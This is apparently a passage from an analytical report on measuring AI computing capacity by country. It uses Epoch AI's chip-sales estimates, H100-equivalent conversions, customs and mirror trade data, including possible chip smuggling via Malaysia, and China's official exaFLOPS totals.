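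The capacity Europe needs to reach a given share of the world total also depends on how fast that total grows. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace of additions, for four years, it would end up 39 times as large. Europe would then need about 117 times its present capacity to go from 5% to 15%. If world capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, Europe would need about 15 times its present capacity.

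No official statistic can currently track progress towards the target. The OECD's data contain no quantities, and the EU's published power totals do not separate AI from other uses and cover only the EU. The Commission could fix part of this by asking operators how many accelerators of each model they have and converting the counts to H100e or any other unit. It would still need a figure for the rest of the world, where operators have no duty to report to it.

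## Accelerator sales: counting chips versus adding up their computing power

Data-centre operators rarely publish how many AI chips they have, but the companies that sell the chips publish their revenue. Epoch AI combines this revenue with estimated prices to work out how many chips of each model have reached customers since 2022, then converts the totals to H100e. The result is probably the best public estimate of the world's AI hardware. It includes both the number of chips and their total computing power, and a country's share of one can differ greatly from its share of the other. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 15% of the world's AI chips but just over 5% of the computing power.

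### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but seldom breaks it down by model. Epoch AI, according to its *Methodology*, splits the revenue among models mostly by using what Nvidia's executives say when they present results. It then divides each model's revenue by the model's average price, based on prices from press reports and analysts, to get the number of chips.

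The H20 is a simple example. Nvidia made this slowed-down chip for China to comply with US export rules, and sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $13,000 that year, with a central value of about $11,400. The H20's 8-bit peak is about 15% of the H100's, so:

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

404,000 × 0.15 ≈ 60,000 H100e

At $13,000 each, the same revenue would mean 354,000 chips, and at $10,000 it would mean 460,000. Epoch AI combines many such ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the confidence interval. For one chip model in one quarter, most intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times the estimate.

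Google's TPUs take more guesswork. Google buys them through Broadcom, which had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those, or $12 billion. TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and assembly and allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

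A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin and for $10,000 at a 50% margin. If Broadcom's margin were 50% instead of 60%, the same revenue would mean 25% more chips.

Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, mostly the newer 910C. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, half of them the older 910B. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, these come to about 555,000 and 390,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis's chip count is 15% higher than Bernstein's, but its computing power total is 43% higher because it includes a larger share of 910Cs, each of which counts for more than two 910Bs.

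### How well the estimates have held up

The model can be checked against a few company disclosures. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amount to 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells shipped outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low, but the total in H100e is about 7% too low because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s. Huang's figures were round numbers, so the true errors could be somewhat different, but this is a good result for a model built from revenue and press reports.

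*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by the Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, well below that range. The researchers had based their estimate on two large data centres built for Anthropic, which they assumed held about half of all Trainium2 chips. They had put 1.3 million chips in those two sites alone, nearly as many as Amazon disclosed in total.

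Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and kept its old estimate on the page for comparison. The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, or roughly 5% of the 15 million announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An error of that size is tolerable in a world total, but the true number was well outside Epoch AI's range, which is a reason to treat the ranges for less open companies as too narrow.

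### The world total and its growth

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s (20 million H100e) by the end of 2025. That computing power came from roughly 20 million chips. The two totals match by coincidence. Early chips were weaker than an H100 and recent ones are stronger, so the average was close to one H100e per chip.

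Published growth rates are easy to misread because some are for this total and others are for the amount sold each quarter. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's "total available computing capacity" had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. But Epoch AI had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, so it was the growth rate of the capacity added each quarter.

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave a lower growth rate for quarterly additions, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months. The lower rate doesn't prove that growth slowed in 2026, because the older trend included 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold, and the newer one doesn't. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by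 July.

The total tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. The table shows what those figures imply and extends them, assuming sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

| | Sold in the year, million H100e | Growth in sales | Total sold by year-end, million H100e | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | | 6.7 | |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.7× | 20 | 3.0× |
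| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 2.5× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 2.5× | 137 | 2.6× |

The two growth rates converge as the boom continues, but they would diverge again if sales stalled. If companies sold no more in 2026 than in 2025, sales growth would be zero, but the total would still rise by two-thirds. Under the table's assumption, the total would have reached roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, or less if there was a lull in sales before Rubin.

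### Chips that are sold but not running

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach a data centre and go into service. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025 if this takes one quarter, but only about 12 million if it takes two. The gap is large because sales are growing so fast that recent sales always make up a big part of the total. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a figure of 20.2 million H100e for the end of March 2026, which fits a lag of one quarter.

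The lag could easily differ between countries. Sales data will overstate the working capacity of a country that buys chips faster than it can connect data centres to the grid.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired or failed chips, but this probably inflates its totals only slightly. In its January 2026 data, companies sold about 870,000 chips in 2022, mostly Nvidia A100s. If all of them had since been scrapped, its chip count would be about 4% too high and its H100e total 1.4% too high.

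Epoch AI leaves out some accelerator makers altogether, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Epoch AI believes that the omitted makers' chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it acknowledges that its research on most of these makers was shallow.

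An omission that hardly affects the world total can matter for one country. Epoch AI originally left out Cambricon, a Chinese designer, but has since added it. Cambricon's annual report says it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. About 7,200 of these were probably small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. At 0.26 H100e each, they come to about 29,000 H100e. This is only 0.1% of the world total, but equal to 5% of what Huawei sold that year. Epoch AI still leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin.

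### Where the count and the computing power disagree

The difference is clearest in China. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 data to add up the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and those that Huawei sold. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, two earlier models, to meet US export rules.

| | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
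| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 | 0.65 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,250,000 | 708,000 | 0.57 |
| Total | 2,983,000 | 1,086,000 | 0.36 |

The H20 makes up half of the chips but a fifth of the computing power. About 88,500 of Nvidia's B200s, enough to fill some 1,230 NVL72 racks, would match the peak computing power of all 1.5 million H20s. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, where its fast memory helps. Spending would also be a misleading measure, because at Epoch AI's approximate prices, Chinese buyers paid about $18 billion for the H20s, while the equivalent B200s would have cost about $3.3 billion.

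The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 15% fewer AI chips than in the first quarter, but their total computing power was 40% higher. Nvidia had almost stopped selling H20s after the US government restricted them in April, and Blackwells were replacing H100s.

The number of chips and their total computing power also grew at different rates for Google's TPUs, though the gap was smaller. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping a new model, the TPU 8i, which probably explains part of the increase.

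Two invented countries show how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 300,000 | 0 |
| H100s | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| B200s | 0 | 80,000 |
| Total chips | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Total H100e | 145,000 | 222,000 |

Country A has four times as many chips as Country B, but Country B has 1.5 times as much computing power. If Country B replaced its H100s with 10,000 Rubins, it would have 10% fewer chips but about 30% more computing power.

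H100e is the better measure of AI capacity, but the chip count depends less on knowing the mix of chip models. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after experts advised that Google switches production to new TPU models faster than the researchers had assumed. According to You and colleagues, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their computing power by 36%. Someone who used only the chip count would have had little to correct, but would also have missed most of the added computing power.

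### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

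Dividing sales between companies requires further estimates. Nvidia discloses that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, the researchers divide this half using analysts' estimates, then compare the result with each company's investment spending. For example, they raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure. The American total is more certain than the split between the five companies, because wrongly assigning some of Amazon's chips to Google doesn't change it.

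China's share covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, but not smuggled chips. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. Even if all 100,000 were H100s, they would add only half a percentage point to China's share of the 2025 total. Epoch AI has since made its own estimate of smuggled chips, which its *FAQ* describes as an optional addition to its charts.

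The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented, and Epoch AI counts those chips as belonging to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, which xAI still owns. Counting by owner also excludes from China's share any chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds.

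The ownership data also do not show where the chips are, and they provide little information about most countries. The five American companies and China account for about 76% of the world total. The remaining 24% includes American firms such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, so companies from outside the United States and China together own less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The data cannot be used to rank France against Japan or India.

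### What a target of 100,000 chips leaves open

Governments often announce their plans as a number of chips. India's cabinet approved a shared pool of at least 10,000 GPUs in March 2024, and by late 2025 the government counted about 38,000. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs, with up to 50,000 for the government's projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that each of its planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI models, would have around 100,000 "last-generation" chips, presumably meaning the latest generation.

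The model of chip matters more than anything else in such a target:

| Chip | H100e from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 15,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 77,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 233,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 253,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 880,000 |

A gigafactory with 100,000 B200s would have less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 2 in November 2026, and one with 100,000 Rubins would have about four-fifths. The Commission's wording at least rules out old chips, and it means a delayed gigafactory could be far more powerful than one built on time. A target of 100,000 chips that names no generation gives officials a reason to buy cheaper ones. At Epoch AI's prices, 100,000 A100s would cost about $1.2 billion and 100,000 B200s about $3.7 billion. Both would meet such a target, but the B200s would have eight times the computing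 power.

A chip count also doesn't show who controls the chips or whether they can work together. India's pool consists of several models that private companies own and rent out at subsidised prices, so the 38,000 figure measures accessible capacity. The Korean total is split among the government and four corporate groups, which would probably have bought some of the chips anyway. Only the European target is for chips at a single site, where they could train one large model.

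Governments could fix most of this by publishing how many chips of each model they have bought, whether the chips are installed or still on order, and how many are at each site.

### When one chip counts as two GPUs

Even the number of GPUs is ambiguous, because it can refer to dies or packages. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the finished component, which can hold several dies and their memory. The H100 package has one processor die, while the B200 package has two, joined so closely that software can treat them as one GPU. Most counts, including Epoch AI's, are of packages.

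Nvidia has twice changed how it counts GPUs in its rack names. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025 Huang said that calling a Blackwell package one GPU had been a mistake, and Nvidia named the planned Rubin rack NVL144, although it would also have 72 packages. In January 2026 Nvidia presented the Rubin rack under the name NVL72.

Between those two dates, Huang showed a slide with 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. A note in small print read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Nvidia had therefore sold 3 million Blackwell packages, 25% fewer than the 4 million Hoppers, although the slide made it look as if Blackwell had outsold Hopper by 50%.

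The Korean announcement came in the same week as that slide. Its 260,000 GPUs come to about 660,000 H100e if they are Blackwell packages, but half that if Nvidia was counting dies, as it did on the slide.

Converting to H100e removes the ambiguity only if the count and the conversion rate use the same unit. Three million Blackwell packages at 2.5 H100e each equal about 7.6 million H100e, as do 6 million dies at half that rate. An analyst who multiplied the 6 million on the slide by the package rate would get about 15 million. The overcount of 7.6 million H100e would be seven times what all of China's companies owned.

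## Customs records as a measure of where AI chips end up

Chip companies' revenue shows how many AI chips exist and roughly who owns them, but not which country they are in. Customs records give a better idea of location, because most countries import nearly all their AI hardware and importers have to declare what they bring in. However, the records give values in dollars, under product categories that mix AI hardware with ordinary computers.

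### The product codes

An importer declares each shipment's value, its country of origin and a product code. Nearly all countries use the same six-digit codes, from a list called the Harmonized System (HS). Many add digits for finer categories, and American codes have ten.

The United States records GPU imports under the code 8542310040. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by the US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), finds that these recorded imports are far too small given the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. The economists think this is probably because most GPUs cross the border on a graphics card or inside a server, and the importer declares the card or server instead of the GPU.

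The same thing happens with chips in general. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth. The country should therefore import around 15% of world production, but its recorded chip imports in 2023 were $40 billion, or 3% of the world's chip imports. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, cars and computers.

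De Soyres and colleagues therefore add up three six-digit codes for the products that contain the chips:

| Code | Official category | AI example | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Nvidia DGX server | General-purpose servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Nvidia HGX baseboard, which holds the GPUs in a server | Various add-on units |
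| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards | Cases, circuit boards and other parts |

For the third code, the economists' example of AI hardware is Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards, which can run AI programs but sell mainly to people who play video games.

Adding the codes together avoids discrepancies that arise when two countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, the code for servers, while Taiwan put more under each of the other two codes. A researcher who used only the server code would get very different totals from the two countries' records.

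### Two measures of AI trade

World trade under the three codes exceeded $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65% from a year earlier. Much of the growth came from the United States. Chinese imports jumped early in 2025 and fell in the second quarter, which de Soyres and colleagues link to political tension and restrictions on high-tech exports. In the same quarter, Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States equalled about 14% of its GDP.

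Only part of the $272 billion was for AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) data tables published with the note show world imports under the three codes of about $24 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February, before the AI boom. Imports averaged about $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If trade in ordinary computers and parts had stayed at its early 2022 level, it would have made up nearly half of the total for the first half of 2025.

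The estimate for AI hardware depends on how much trade is assumed to be ordinary goods. Subtracting $22 billion a month for ordinary goods leaves about $23 billion for AI. If ordinary trade had instead grown by a fifth since 2022, the remainder would be about $19 billion. Rising prices add to the problem. According to IDC, the average price of a server without accelerators rose by a third in the year to mid-2026, and an analyst who subtracted a fixed amount for ordinary goods would count that increase as AI hardware.

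The World Trade Organization's broader classification has about 100 product lines, including raw silicon and the machines that make chips. These goods made up about 15% of world merchandise trade in the first half of 2025, compared with about 2% for goods under the three codes.

*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) uses the finer, ten-digit American codes. A large language model classified the codes by whether their products go into building and running AI infrastructure. By this measure, AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Imports of these goods had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other goods, which implies that their share in 2023 was about 15%.

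Sorting product codes with a language model is quick, and other researchers can repeat it. But the model can only classify whole codes, so if a ten-digit code covers servers with and without GPUs, either all of them count as AI-related or none do. The results also seem to depend on the researcher's choices. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026), an article about Waugh's study on the Minneapolis Fed's website, reports that AI-related imports "more than doubled" over the same two years and that other imports fell. The article and the paper's abstract probably use different product lists or different periods.

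Both studies use definitions suited to studying trade. Waugh wanted to know how much of the American trade deficit AI explains, and he estimates that the deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. Equipment that performs no calculations matters as much for that question as a GPU of the same value, but a measure of computing capacity has to exclude such equipment.

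### From trade values to computing power

Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz built Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer to measure computing capacity. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Any estimate based on these two sources faces the same problems.

The first step is to remove ordinary goods from the customs totals. Besides subtracting a baseline, an analyst can divide a shipment's value by its number of items or weight, which detailed customs records often include. A server that costs $250,000 almost certainly contains accelerators, and one that costs $10,000 almost certainly doesn't.

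Customs records are also hard to interpret because the same chip can cross several borders. Taiwanese companies sell boards to factories in Mexico, which build them into servers for the American market. Waugh found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of American trade in AI-related goods, and Mexico is also a major buyer of American exports of them. Some parts may therefore leave the United States and come back inside a finished machine.

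Suppose Taiwan exports $10 billion of GPU boards, $4 billion of them to the United States and $6 billion to Mexico. Mexican factories add cases, memory, power supplies and labour worth $2 billion, then export all the finished servers to the United States.

| Billions of dollars | Imports | Exports | Imports minus exports | Boards that stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
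| Mexico | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Counting only imports assigns Mexico a third of the hardware, although every board has left the country. Subtracting exports gives the right world total, but it makes Mexico's figure negative and the United States' figure too high, because the servers are worth more than the boards inside them. If Mexico kept $500 million of boards for its own data centre, they could easily go unnoticed in the net figure. The analyst has to track the boards themselves and exclude the value that the factories add.

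AEI notes that UN trade data treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen counts as an export twice.

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer. Nearly every such chip that ends up elsewhere must therefore leave Taiwan, so Taiwan's export records can be used to check what other countries declare. However, these records show only the next stop, which may be a factory in Mexico or Malaysia.

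The main exception is hardware that a country makes for its own use. Huawei's Ascend chips can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without passing through customs, so Epoch AI needs production data to count them. Without that data, a country that replaced imports with its own chips would appear to have stopped adding capacity.

The last problem is converting dollars to computing power. The same computing power costs more than five times as much in H20s as in B200s, and customs codes don't give the chip model. This step therefore needs outside evidence about which models each country could buy. Once that is settled, the rest is addition:

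H100e added = H100e imported + H100e made at home − H100e exported

Dividing each country's result by the world total gives its share.

### The national shares

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures cover located capacity, some of which may not be running yet.

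何 also reports that the United States received 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its figures warrant some care, but its 72% and 10% match Epoch AI's own.

The 78% suggests that the American share is rising quickly. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the first half of 2026 added about 13 million more. For the American share of the total to be 72%, the share up to the end of 2025 must have been about 68%. This estimate is rough because hardware takes time to get from the chip company to its final country.

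China's two shares imply that the average AI chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The 10% is about twice China's share in Epoch AI's ownership data, which was just over 5% at the end of 2025. On a total of 20 million H100e, the difference is about one million. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025. If the explorer includes them, they could account for most of the difference.

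The chip counts also support this conclusion. China has 15% of the world's chips in the ownership data and 18% in the explorer, and those three extra percentage points of chips come with about five extra points of computing power. The additional chips would therefore have to be more powerful than the world average. Smuggled chips probably are, since few people would risk smuggling an H20. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets cover different periods and use different methods.

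The two measures are closer for the United States. The five largest American owners held 71% at the end of 2025, and other American companies add to that. Americans therefore probably own a larger share than the United States hosts, and the difference is American-owned hardware in other countries.

The explorer counts servers that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as Malaysian. Epoch AI also leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimate, because American rules generally allow them, with some restrictions.

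### Two records of the same trade

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' statistics, as an export in one and an import in the other. Trade economists call these paired records mirror data and compare them to find errors and fraud. For example, the American and Taiwanese totals for July 2025 agreed, but the codes differed.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, which leaves $3.2 billion unexplained.

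Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, with servers missing from Malaysia's records but present in China's. Since 2025, anyone shipping AI chips of American origin out of Malaysia has needed a permit, so a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. The same smuggler has less to hide on arrival in China, because American export controls are not Chinese law.

Malaysian officials have caught exporters making false declarations of this kind. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The exporter had declared them as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second case, in which the servers were declared as electric components. Both shipments were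 bound for elsewhere in Asia. The seizures came after the period that Juniewicz studied, so they show that such false declarations happen but not that they explain the $3.2 billion.

There are innocent reasons for mirror data to disagree:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. Even if this added 10%, it would explain only about $60 million.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Over two full years, this should mostly even out.
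- The exporter and the importer may choose different codes. If Malaysian firms honestly declared servers as computer parts, much of the gap could disappear once all three codes were added together.
- The goods may travel through a third place. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they believe it is going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore.

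The last of these explanations deserves some weight because Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the American company Super Micro can ship up to 5,000 server racks a month from Johor, the state next to Singapore, and that the Taiwanese firm Wiwynn also has a plant there. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, which would equal 1,600 racks at an assumed $100,000 each, and China can legally buy ordinary servers. Comparing these records with Singapore's and Hong Kong's would help to test this explanation.

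Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence supports little more than that. The two countries recorded the trade differently, but the gap doesn't show whether the servers contained restricted chips, who sent them or whether anyone broke a law.

The gap doesn't set an upper limit on smuggling either. If a smuggler gives both countries the same false description, the two records match. Servers that go through a different country don't affect the Malaysian figures. If the whole $3.2 billion went on eight-H100 servers at an assumed $250,000 each, that would be about 12,800 servers, or 102,000 H100e, which is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

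Records from a third country can show whether enough hardware was available. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That one month's shipments were worth about half of the imports China recorded from Malaysia in two years. But the category includes laptops as well as AI servers, and most of the hardware may well have stayed in Malaysia, which was building many data centres.

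Investigators need documents about particular shipments to establish diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, traced chips through six months of government records and counted only those that the documents or trade data explicitly mentioned. It believes its count is almost certainly too low. The report also describes Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. National trade totals would not show that one company imported so much. The imports don't prove diversion, however, since the company could be running the chips in data centres in the region.

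## China's official exaFLOPS total and an independent count of its chips

Customs records miss the AI chips that China makes for itself, but the Chinese government publishes a total that should include them. China appears to be the only large country with an official figure for its AI computing power. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put it at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June 2026. Official announcements usually leave out the number format and which machines they count, and without these details a reader can easily misjudge the computing power by a factor of eight.

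### How CAICT builds its total

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, gives the fullest account of a method for measuring computing power. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) divides computing power into three kinds: "basic" from servers that run on CPUs, "intelligent" from accelerators, and supercomputing from large scientific machines. It excludes personal computers, phones and small devices outside data centres.

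"Intelligent" therefore describes the hardware, regardless of its use. The category includes a GPU server that only renders video but excludes a CPU server that runs an AI model. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) uses the same three categories and adds them up to get the national total.

For AI servers, the formula in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) is:

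intelligent computing power = sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped in the year × average computing power of an AI server that year)

The formula for ordinary servers is the same. The 2021 edition counted accelerator chips instead of AI servers. Shipment figures come from IDC and Gartner, so CAICT, a Chinese state institute, depends on the same kind of private data as Berkeley Lab. The six years come from a standard for how long organisations keep servers, not from records of when machines are retired. For supercomputers, CAICT uses the TOP500, a similar Chinese list and data from manufacturers. It converts all performance figures to their 32-bit equivalents.

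The table combines the 2022 white paper with CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), which covers 2023. An asterisk marks a derived figure.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers shipped in six years | 19.6 million | 21.9 million |
| Their computing power, exaFLOPS | 95 | 140 |
| AI servers shipped in six years | 0.5 million | 1.14 million |
| Their computing power, exaFLOPS | 104 | 289 |
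| Supercomputers, exaFLOPS | 3 | 5 |
| Total, exaFLOPS | 202 | 435 |
| TFLOP/s per general-purpose server* | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| TFLOP/s per AI server* | 208 | 254 |

In 2023, AI servers were 5% of the machines and had two-thirds of the computing power.

CAICT probably converts AI chips' performance to a 32-bit figure by halving their 16-bit rate. Its average for AI servers shipped from 2016 to 2021 is about 208 TFLOP/s. A server with eight Nvidia A100s reaches only 156 TFLOP/s at the ordinary 32-bit rate of 19.5 per chip, and many of the servers shipped in those years were older or smaller. Halving the 16-bit rate gives 156 TFLOP/s for a single A100, eight times its ordinary 32-bit rate.

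CAICT also applies its method to the rest of the world. It estimated that China had 45% of the world's intelligent computing power in 2021 and the United States had 28%. For 2023, it put the United States at 43% and China at 33%. Even China's 2023 share looks high. According to figures CAICT collected, China bought roughly 28% of the AI servers shipped that year but accounted for only 20% of the spending, so its servers were cheaper and probably weaker than average. If CAICT uses similar averages for every country, it overstates China's share.

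### The ministry's separate count

The ministry's own total at the end of 2023 was 230 exaFLOPS, compared with CAICT's 435. CAICT labels both as 32-bit figures. CAICT starts from servers sold, while the ministry counts what is in data centres.

A notice to companies in Shanghai shows how the ministry collected its data for 2024. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) told companies to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. That threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 25 servers with eight H100s each. The survey therefore leaves out small server rooms and relies on operators' own reports.

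The two totals differ little on ordinary servers. Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, reports that the intelligent part of the official total passed 76 exaFLOPS in June 2024, 65% more than a year earlier. It must therefore have been around 60 at the end of 2023, which leaves about 170 for everything else. That is 6.8 TFLOP/s for each of the 25 million servers then in Chinese data centres, close to CAICT's 6.4. Nearly all of the difference is in AI servers, for which CAICT counts 289 exaFLOPS and the official total includes about 60.

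Either the ministry missed most of the AI servers, or it rated their computing speed differently. If it used the ordinary 32-bit rates on the chips' data sheets while CAICT halved the 16-bit rates, the ministry's figure for the same machines would be several times lower than CAICT's.

### The official series since 2025

In 2025 the official figures became much larger. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of June as 788 exaFLOPS. The reason for the increase appears in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), which labels the 788 exaFLOPS as 16-bit.

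The last column of the table divides each total by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 TFLOP/s.

| Date | ExaFLOPS | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | about 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The December figure comes from GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), and the March figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The July figure comes from the National Data Administration, another government body. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* also labels the July figure as 16-bit, so all the figures since June 2025 probably use the same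 format.

The total rose by 16% in the second quarter of 2026 and then by 12% in July alone. The two bodies may count slightly different things, so the July jump is weak evidence that growth sped up.

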